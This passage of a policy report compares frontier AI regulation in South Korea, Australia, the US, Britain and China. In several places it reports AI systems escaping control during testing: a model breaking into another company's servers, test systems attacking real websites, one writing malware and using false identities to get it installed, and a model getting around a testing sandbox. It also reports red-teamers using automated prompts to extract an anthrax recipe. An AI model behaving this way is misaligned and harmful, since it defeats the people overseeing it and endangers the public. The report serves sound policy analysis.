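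In January the South Korean government believed that no model, domestic or foreign, met all three conditions. At least one model very likely meets the computing condition now, because New York expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register under a law that covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The other two conditions require judgment. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a plausible candidate because of its hacking skills, but 김, writing in November, names no model that meets all three.

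The government will not investigate or sanction qualifying companies for at least the first year, and it may extend that period. After that, it can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,300), but only if the company ignores an order to correct a violation.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Companies whose systems reach 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect life, safety or rights |
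| Due before or at release | Transparency report; large developers also need a published framework and must summarize their risk assessments | Same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Risk assessment and mitigation during development and operation |
| What companies must report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers' internal-use risk summaries, normally quarterly | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; same internal-use summaries | Results of safety measures, to the science minister |
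| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 30 million won, after a company ignores a corrective order |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 22, 2026, with no sanctions for at least a year |

### Australia's reversal

Australia considered a dedicated AI act like the EU's but dropped the idea in 2025 and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age (2026). The government argued that existing frameworks, such as consumer protection law, could also apply to AI. In March 2026, The Conversation's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* criticized this approach. The government had just abandoned its own proposal for an expert advisory body.

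On July 15, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate national standards for AI. A new Office of AI in his department would coordinate them, and a bill would go to parliament in early 2027. The speech was mainly about data centers' energy and water use, payment for creative work, and job protection. He also warned against leaving the country's sovereignty and security to foreign monopolies. Frontier safety became more prominent in September, after he disclosed the Medicare breach.

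In Sydney on October 8, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, proposed safety rules under which the government would set a standard for the quality of a company's risk management and leave the company responsible for finding, testing, reporting and controlling the risks. He argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies face competitive pressure, and that detailed technical rules go out of date as new generations of models appear. According to *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, he compared this approach with the regulation of workplace safety, critical infrastructure, banks and parts of aviation.

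Such a law could work like workplace safety law. A factory owner must look for hazards and control them, including hazards that no regulation mentions, and an inspector can judge whether the owner did so competently. But an AI regulator would have few precedents for deciding whether a company had tested enough, whereas factory inspectors can draw on a long record of accidents.

On November 10 the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

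- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to updated rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Mandatory outside evaluation goes further than the process Charlton outlined, in which companies test their own systems. According to The Straits Times, Defence Minister Richard Marles said independent assessment was important because companies needed to manage the risks better.

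On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from its rapid review of the Medicare breach and accepted all of them. They include considering mandatory deadlines for reporting misaligned behavior and cyber incidents that involve agents, and exploring legal protections for companies that report. According to Information Age, the review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offense for companies whose models cause harm they took no reasonable steps to stop. In accepting that recommendation, the government agreed only to consider options for criminal law reform, not to create the offense.

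None of this was law as of November 10, and the announcement came without a draft bill or a start date. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists other unsettled details, including the definition of a frontier company, the scope of an evaluation, the deadline for reporting an incident and the size of the penalties. Information Age reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, but according to the ministers' statement, quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, companies would only have to allow them. The plan also does not specify whether a model that did badly in an evaluation could still go on sale. The government expected to give more details of the standards by the end of 2026.

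Albanese called Australia a first mover, although laws were already in force in the EU, California and South Korea. Requiring independent evaluation would still take Australia further than California and New York, where large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators but can release a model without using any.

### Letting companies set the standard

SB 53 and RAISE require a company to follow its own framework but let it decide how much risk that framework allows. A company breaks the law if it sets strict limits and fails to meet them, but it can comply easily if it promises little. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

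Companies' safety practices differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and its grades depend on reviewers' judgment. If the grades are even roughly right, though, two companies that both publish a framework can offer the public very different protection. Mistral's last place also suggests that binding duties like the EU's do not guarantee good practice, although the EU could not yet enforce them when the index appeared in July.

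Defenders of the laws reply that enforceable promises are better than the voluntary ones companies made in Seoul in 2024. A company that ignores its framework or misleads the public about it now risks a fine, and one that weakens its framework must publicly explain why. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their safeguards and then verify their claims. They do not consider SB 53 final, and they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of them has since joined the California office that receives companies' filings, and another has joined Anthropic.

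The reply is convincing about companies breaking their promises but less so about companies setting low standards. An auditor in Illinois may find that a company followed its framework, but that does not show that the framework required enough. To judge that, a state needs its own standard, such as the ban on unreasonable risk that New York gave up. Disclosure could eventually help legislators write one if the reports are detailed enough to compare.

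### The preemption fight

Congress could preempt the American state laws, displacing them with a federal law on the same subject, before they have had much time to work. Technology companies want a single national standard because they sell the same models in every state, and state requirements already differ. A company has 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued on December 1, 2026 that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern applies less to SB 53 and RAISE, which place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

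On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 then called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also created a Justice Department task force to sue states and made those with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

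The order did not repeal any state law, which a president cannot do alone, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. But lawsuits and funding threats can influence a legislature. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt them.

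In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have required large developers to publish frameworks much like those SB 53 requires, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but let them keep their laws on how people use or deploy AI.

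Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general able to enforce the federal version. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires summaries of training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because states could not respond to new harms. Keith quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who similarly said that three years is "a lifetime in AI."

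The sponsors then split the draft so that different committees could handle its parts, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires risk management plans, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended this focus by saying that not every AI developer needs the same regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

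As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that deploy AI and set conditions for their own purchases. On November 19 Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and that states could keep stricter requirements. By late November she had published an explanation of the change but no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

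Trahan's version would do less to give companies uniform rules. If Congress allowed a week for incident reports, for example, that would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's stricter 72-hour one. Audit requirements would be harder to compare, since one law might require audits more often and another might give auditors more access. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now.

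The November elections strengthened supporters of a federal floor. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling, and he is drafting a testing and audit bill that would set a floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

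## Testing by agreement: Washington and London

Neither US federal law nor British law requires developers to let the government test a model before release. Companies instead give UK AISI and CAISI early access to models under voluntary agreements. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### The case for voluntary testing

Agreements can take effect long before a law does. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the Commission gained its formal powers over frontier models only in August 2026. By May 2026, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, as The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting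 for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported.

Companies may also share more when they don't face a penalty. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do as well as how well it refuses. A company whose launch could be blocked by a bad result would have a reason to supply only what the law required and to have lawyers check every answer.

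Government testers have secret information that private testers lack, and an evaluator may need it to judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said in November 2026 that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer wants those reviews to be mandatory, but classified expertise is a good reason for a government to do the testing whether it is mandatory or voluntary.

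The last argument is that fixed rules go out of date. When it announced the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK government said the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate it grows eightfold in two years, so a test written into a bill could be far too easy by the time companies had to pass it. NIST drafted its agreements to be flexible for this reason. A law can be flexible too, if it lets a regulator choose the tests or, like the AI Act, requires state-of-the-art methods. The argument is therefore stronger against detailed statutes than against legal duties in general.

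### From the Action Plan to the June order

The Trump administration began with a different priority, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opened with a statement from Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan still assigned CAISI to lead assessments of AI models' effects on national security. It also told regulators to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

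OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the plan. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. Meta was not among them. The agreements cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and to show the government how the United States compares with its competitors.

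CAISI is a fragile institution for this work. No statute establishes it, so an administration can reshape it at will. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director and pushed him out after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had only an acting director, who also runs its parent institute, and a budget of $10 million a year. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

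The White House decided to do more because of Mythos Preview. A draft executive order gave the government 90 days with a model before release, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says he reportedly did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days. Even so, Rozen, a Reuters reporter, described it as a move away from Trump's hands-off approach and noted that testing could cost companies money if it slowed their launches. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

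### What the June order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer finishing a model that is unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. Officials also help the developer choose those partners, aiming to make critical infrastructure more secure.

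Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers a week is still within the framework. The order counts the period back from the model's release to trusted partners, although the law firm King & Spalding describes it as running up to public release. With a model like Mythos Preview, the government's head start would be over by the time the first partners received it.

Unlike a compute threshold, the NSA's test measures what a model can do, but it covers only hacking. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI, which also tests for biological and chemical risks, could still examine that model under its own agreements.

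On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

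There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to score well on a published test and attackers could learn from it. That case does not extend to the procedure, because telling the public which officials receive access, how long they usually keep it and whom they tell about the results would not help an attacker.

In June, the administration also reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports.

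### When a test goes badly

The June order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer that learns its model can break into hospital networks may therefore repair the safeguards, restrict the model to a few partners, postpone the launch, or go ahead as planned.

Even if the developer changes nothing, the government can use what it learns from testing to reduce the damage. The order created a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators cooperate to find software flaws and distribute the fixes. If officials know in May that a model going on sale in June will find a certain kind of flaw, they have a few weeks to help hospitals and water companies fix it.

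Officials can also press a company to wait, as they reportedly did with OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and companies have reasons to comply. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Trump and his defense secretary then outlined a six-month phaseout of Anthropic's tools across the government. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May, Tom's Hardware reported. The dispute did not concern testing before release, but it showed every developer what it might lose by quarreling with the administration. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed among the open questions whether the framework was truly voluntary.

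The scheme is therefore voluntary in law but less so in practice, at least for a company with large federal contracts. This pressure is a poor substitute for a rule because officials can apply it to a company they dislike and spare one they favor, regardless of the test results, and the company receives no formal decision to challenge in court. Companies can also push back, and the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that they do so successfully.

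The framework may become harder to refuse over time. A briefing by the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), called the framework a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight and suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If most developers do allow for them, a company that skips the test will stand out.

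### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The June order does not address escapes like the summer's, which happened during training and testing. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, which covers those stages. The first of its four layers of control is monitoring during training and deployment for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. The other three layers check that this monitoring works.

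The accord leaves the checking to the companies. The Associated Press reported that Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this with the June order, under which the government was to examine models itself. The signatories accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law, but the accord does not call for legislation now.

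Each company chooses its own outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company could pass even if those controls are weak, as under the state laws. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might narrow the differences between them. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating a slowdown.

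On December 3 the administration met representatives of the six companies and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date.

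The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The phrase "internal standards" also suggests that each company can write its own. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, and the December statement set deadlines but no penalty for missing them. Outsiders could at least see a missed deadline, whereas they have no similar way to check compliance with the August framework.

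The accord also makes CAISI's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. One possible answer is that only the government can do the classified tests. The White House has not answered the question, but its new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. Trump announced the Force, a group of senior officials, on October 4.

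### How UK AISI gets access and uses it

UK AISI has no legal right to see a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies give it early access under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview. In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Access was interrupted in September, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold back new models, but Narayan confirmed on October 12 that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

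In return, companies get testing by technical specialists who can find dangerous flaws before the public does. The institute has more than 100 of them, including some from the intelligence agencies. The New York Times watched four of them try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct questions, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

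Other teams measure what models can do. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. It would take a skilled human about 20 hours, but by May recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The institute also studies chemical and biological weapons, whether chatbots can change people's political opinions, and whether models recognize a test and behave differently during it. Its work covers much more than the hacking benchmark in the US order.

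The government has given the institute £360 million (about $480 million). This evidently covers several years, since the Associated Press puts the institute's annual budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Even so, the institute pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many have turned down offers of far more from AI companies.

Companies decide how much to tell the institute, and they do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. A tester who finds a dangerous ability may therefore be unable to tell where it came from or whether the next model will have it too. The institute shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies.

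Testing can also cause incidents. In the tests with live internet access that UK AISI disclosed in August, 10 of the 122 systems targeted real websites, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper. One wrote malicious software and used false identities to try to persuade software owners to install it. The attempts caused no real harm, but the institute suspended some testing, including further work on Mythos, and acknowledged that it should have supervised the models more closely.

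### The bill Britain has not introduced

The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and that July the new Labour government told Parliament it would seek to legislate. In October 2025, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* described an AI bill as forthcoming. The government had not introduced a bill by November 2026, when a Commons committee called for one, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

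Ministers have instead defended a system in which existing regulators oversee AI according to its use. The data protection regulator handles personal data, for example, and Ofcom handles online safety. This is reasonable for a chatbot in a bank, but less helpful for a model that breaks into a company's servers during a test, before anyone has put it to use.

Narayan has kept legislation as an option. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first incidents, he told Reuters that the government would "of course" look at regulation if it seemed useful. According to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*, he added that he cared more about public safety than about the mechanism. On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the full range of interventions was under consideration. Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world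 on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

His October 12 speech was firmer in tone. Narayan (2026) told an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He also told developers not to release any system whose risks they cannot adequately control, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Asked whether British safeguards were futile while Washington wanted companies to regulate themselves, he said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*).

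The measures he announced that day were more modest. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. It would also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, for instance so that organizations identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, objected that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to AI companies.

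Narayan argued for this order of events on the grounds that expertise has to come first. He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. A British AI law would indeed be weak without UK AISI behind it. But the comparison supports legislation at least as well, because the inspectors of 1833 enforced an act of Parliament and had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas UK AISI sees only what companies choose to show it.

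Narayan also has not said what would make a law necessary. The summer's escapes and the Medicare breach were all public by October, but the government still did not propose a law.

### Dominance and influence

The two governments use similar agreements for different reasons. Trump's June order attributes America's lead in AI to its talent and its refusal to burden the industry with regulation. It describes advanced AI as a source of national strength that also creates security problems, and aims to deploy "the best and most secure technology" quickly. Testing serves that aim by letting the government see new hacking tools early and giving it some time to strengthen its defenses. If the administration is right that the country is in a race, a rule that kept an American model off the market would work against that aim.

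Britain has no comparable lead to protect. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Narayan has said that foreign companies develop much of the technology on which Britain's economy and security will depend. He argued in October that if the state has no meaningful control over that technology, neither do the people it represents. In his written statement, he also said that government cannot rely solely on the developers to assess the risks.

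British ministers hope that expertise will give Britain some of the influence it lacks as a producer of AI. The institute has become a model for other governments, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, traveled to Australia in 2025 to meet leaders. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's help to other countries and to AI companies. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its principles would include prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

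These aims may explain why the two bodies treat their findings differently. An institute that wants to shape international standards has to publish enough to convince other governments that its methods work, while a government that regards test results as intelligence about its own and its rivals' capabilities has more reason to keep them secret.

The United States would also have more leverage than Britain in a dispute with a developer. Most frontier developers are American, so Congress could require them to submit to testing wherever they sell their models. Britain could set conditions only for its own market, and companies that objected could end the voluntary access on which UK AISI depends.

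### Testing without consequences

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight, and contrasted this with the mandatory trials for medicines. She also doubted the reviewers' independence because CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public importance should be explained in public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

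In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, saying "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation." In its view, companies should police themselves before release and the criminal law should deal with harm afterwards. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That provision is better suited to prosecuting criminals who misuse a model than developers whose model escapes during a test, because prosecutors would usually have to show that someone intended the intrusion.

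Britain replies that testing already makes models safer. Narayan has said that UK AISI works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies cannot be left to mark their own homework. The institute tests companies' models but cannot block their release.

The British reply is convincing when a problem is easy to fix. If testers find a prompt that gets around a safeguard, the developer wants to block it as much as the government does. Their interests diverge when the only fix is a long delay or no fix is known. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies have kept releasing new models. They may have fixed the worst problems before release, but outsiders cannot check this while the institute keeps so many of its findings private.

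Publishing more test results would provide some of the missing consequences without a new law, because customers, investors and legislators could react to bad results. Washington has moved towards publishing less since June. London can also threaten legislation, which could persuade a reluctant company to cooperate, but that threat has weakened somewhat since Labour first promised a law in 2024.

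## China: state assessment before public launch

Unlike the British and American testers, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can hold back a launch. Before opening a chatbot to the public, a company must assess the service and file it with the CAC. The assessment mainly concerns what the chatbot says, especially about politics. It does not measure whether the model could evade its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon.

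### Which services must file

The duty comes from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The measures are binding and apply to companies that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through programming interfaces.

Article 17 requires only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The measures do not define the phrase, but in practice it covers many services. A general chatbot clearly qualifies, since anyone can ask it about the news. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that most new models open to the public must register and pass a series of tests before release.

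Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company can therefore train a model, test it and use it internally without filing anything under the measures. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to act against it by technical means, such as blocking access.

### Testing the data and the answers

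The measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, provided instructions in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud company were among the organizations that helped draft it.

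A catalogue of Chinese standards lists this one as "recommended", so a company does not break the law merely by not following it. But the standard's introduction says it supports the filing process, and a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting a filing accepted.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, and promoting separatism, terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

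A company preparing a chatbot starts by checking its training data. Before collecting from a website or other source, it reviews a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it must leave that source out. It repeats the check after collection, filters everything it has kept, and then tests the filtered data.

To test the chatbot's answers, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and updates them monthly. It also needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Those it should answer include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing every sensitive question.

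| What the assessment tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
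| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The pass marks apply to the whole sample, not to each type of risk, so a chatbot could pass even if it gave an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism. If terrorism has the minimum of 50 questions out of 2,000, about 25 of them will appear in a sample of 1,000, and a chatbot that fails only those will score about 97.5%. It would probably pass the refusal test too. The minimum there is 20 questions out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and answering those 12 instead of refusing would give a refusal rate of 96%. The CAC might still object to such a chatbot.

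Many of the other requirements protect users and the people whose data the company collects. The company must get consent to train on personal information and let users opt out of training on what they type, for example within four clicks. It must also take complaints and protect minors. A few requirements cover the security of the model itself. The company must check for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses planted by an attacker, and keep the computers that train the model separate from those that serve the public. It must reassess the service after an important update.

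### Filing, waiting and inspection

The CAC has made the Article 17 filing a condition of launch, although the article reads more like a duty to notify than a duty to ask permission. It refers to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the measures, then released several major products once the rules took effect.

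By the end of 2024 the CAC had announced 302 completed filings, 238 of them from that year, and the total is certainly higher now. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. That is not a count of filings, because one model can support several services and some models never reach the public. The measures set no deadline for the CAC to deal with a filing, so a company cannot be sure of its launch date when it applies.

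The CAC keeps its powers after launch. Under Article 19, a company must cooperate with inspections and explain its training data and algorithms when officials ask. If it finds that its chatbot has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the problem. Officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

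### What the check leaves out

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. A question about making explosives might come under terrorism, but the test would show only whether the chatbot refuses to answer, not whether the model could answer if someone later removed its safeguards. Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, write that the 2023 measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly traces the standards to the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable (2025).

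Article 2 exempts internal use from the check. If a Chinese company's unreleased model broke into another company's servers during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the filing rules would not have required anyone to examine that model beforehand. A separate binding rule from 2025 would require the company to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities, but Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company would not have to tell the public.

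Open-weight models leave a larger regulatory gap in China than elsewhere because so many leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters. The measures regulate services, so a developer that posts a model for download and runs no chatbot has a good argument that it does not need to file. Most large developers run a chatbot, so the CAC sees some version of the model, but anyone who downloads a copy can remove the safeguards the company tested. In August, researchers reported that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had got around a testing sandbox, according to CNA.

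It is also unclear how closely companies follow the standard. CSET doubts that they will always do so while rushing to develop new models. Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year (The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, 2026). The other five may have given unpublished results to the CAC, but outsiders cannot check.

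### "Powerful but governable"

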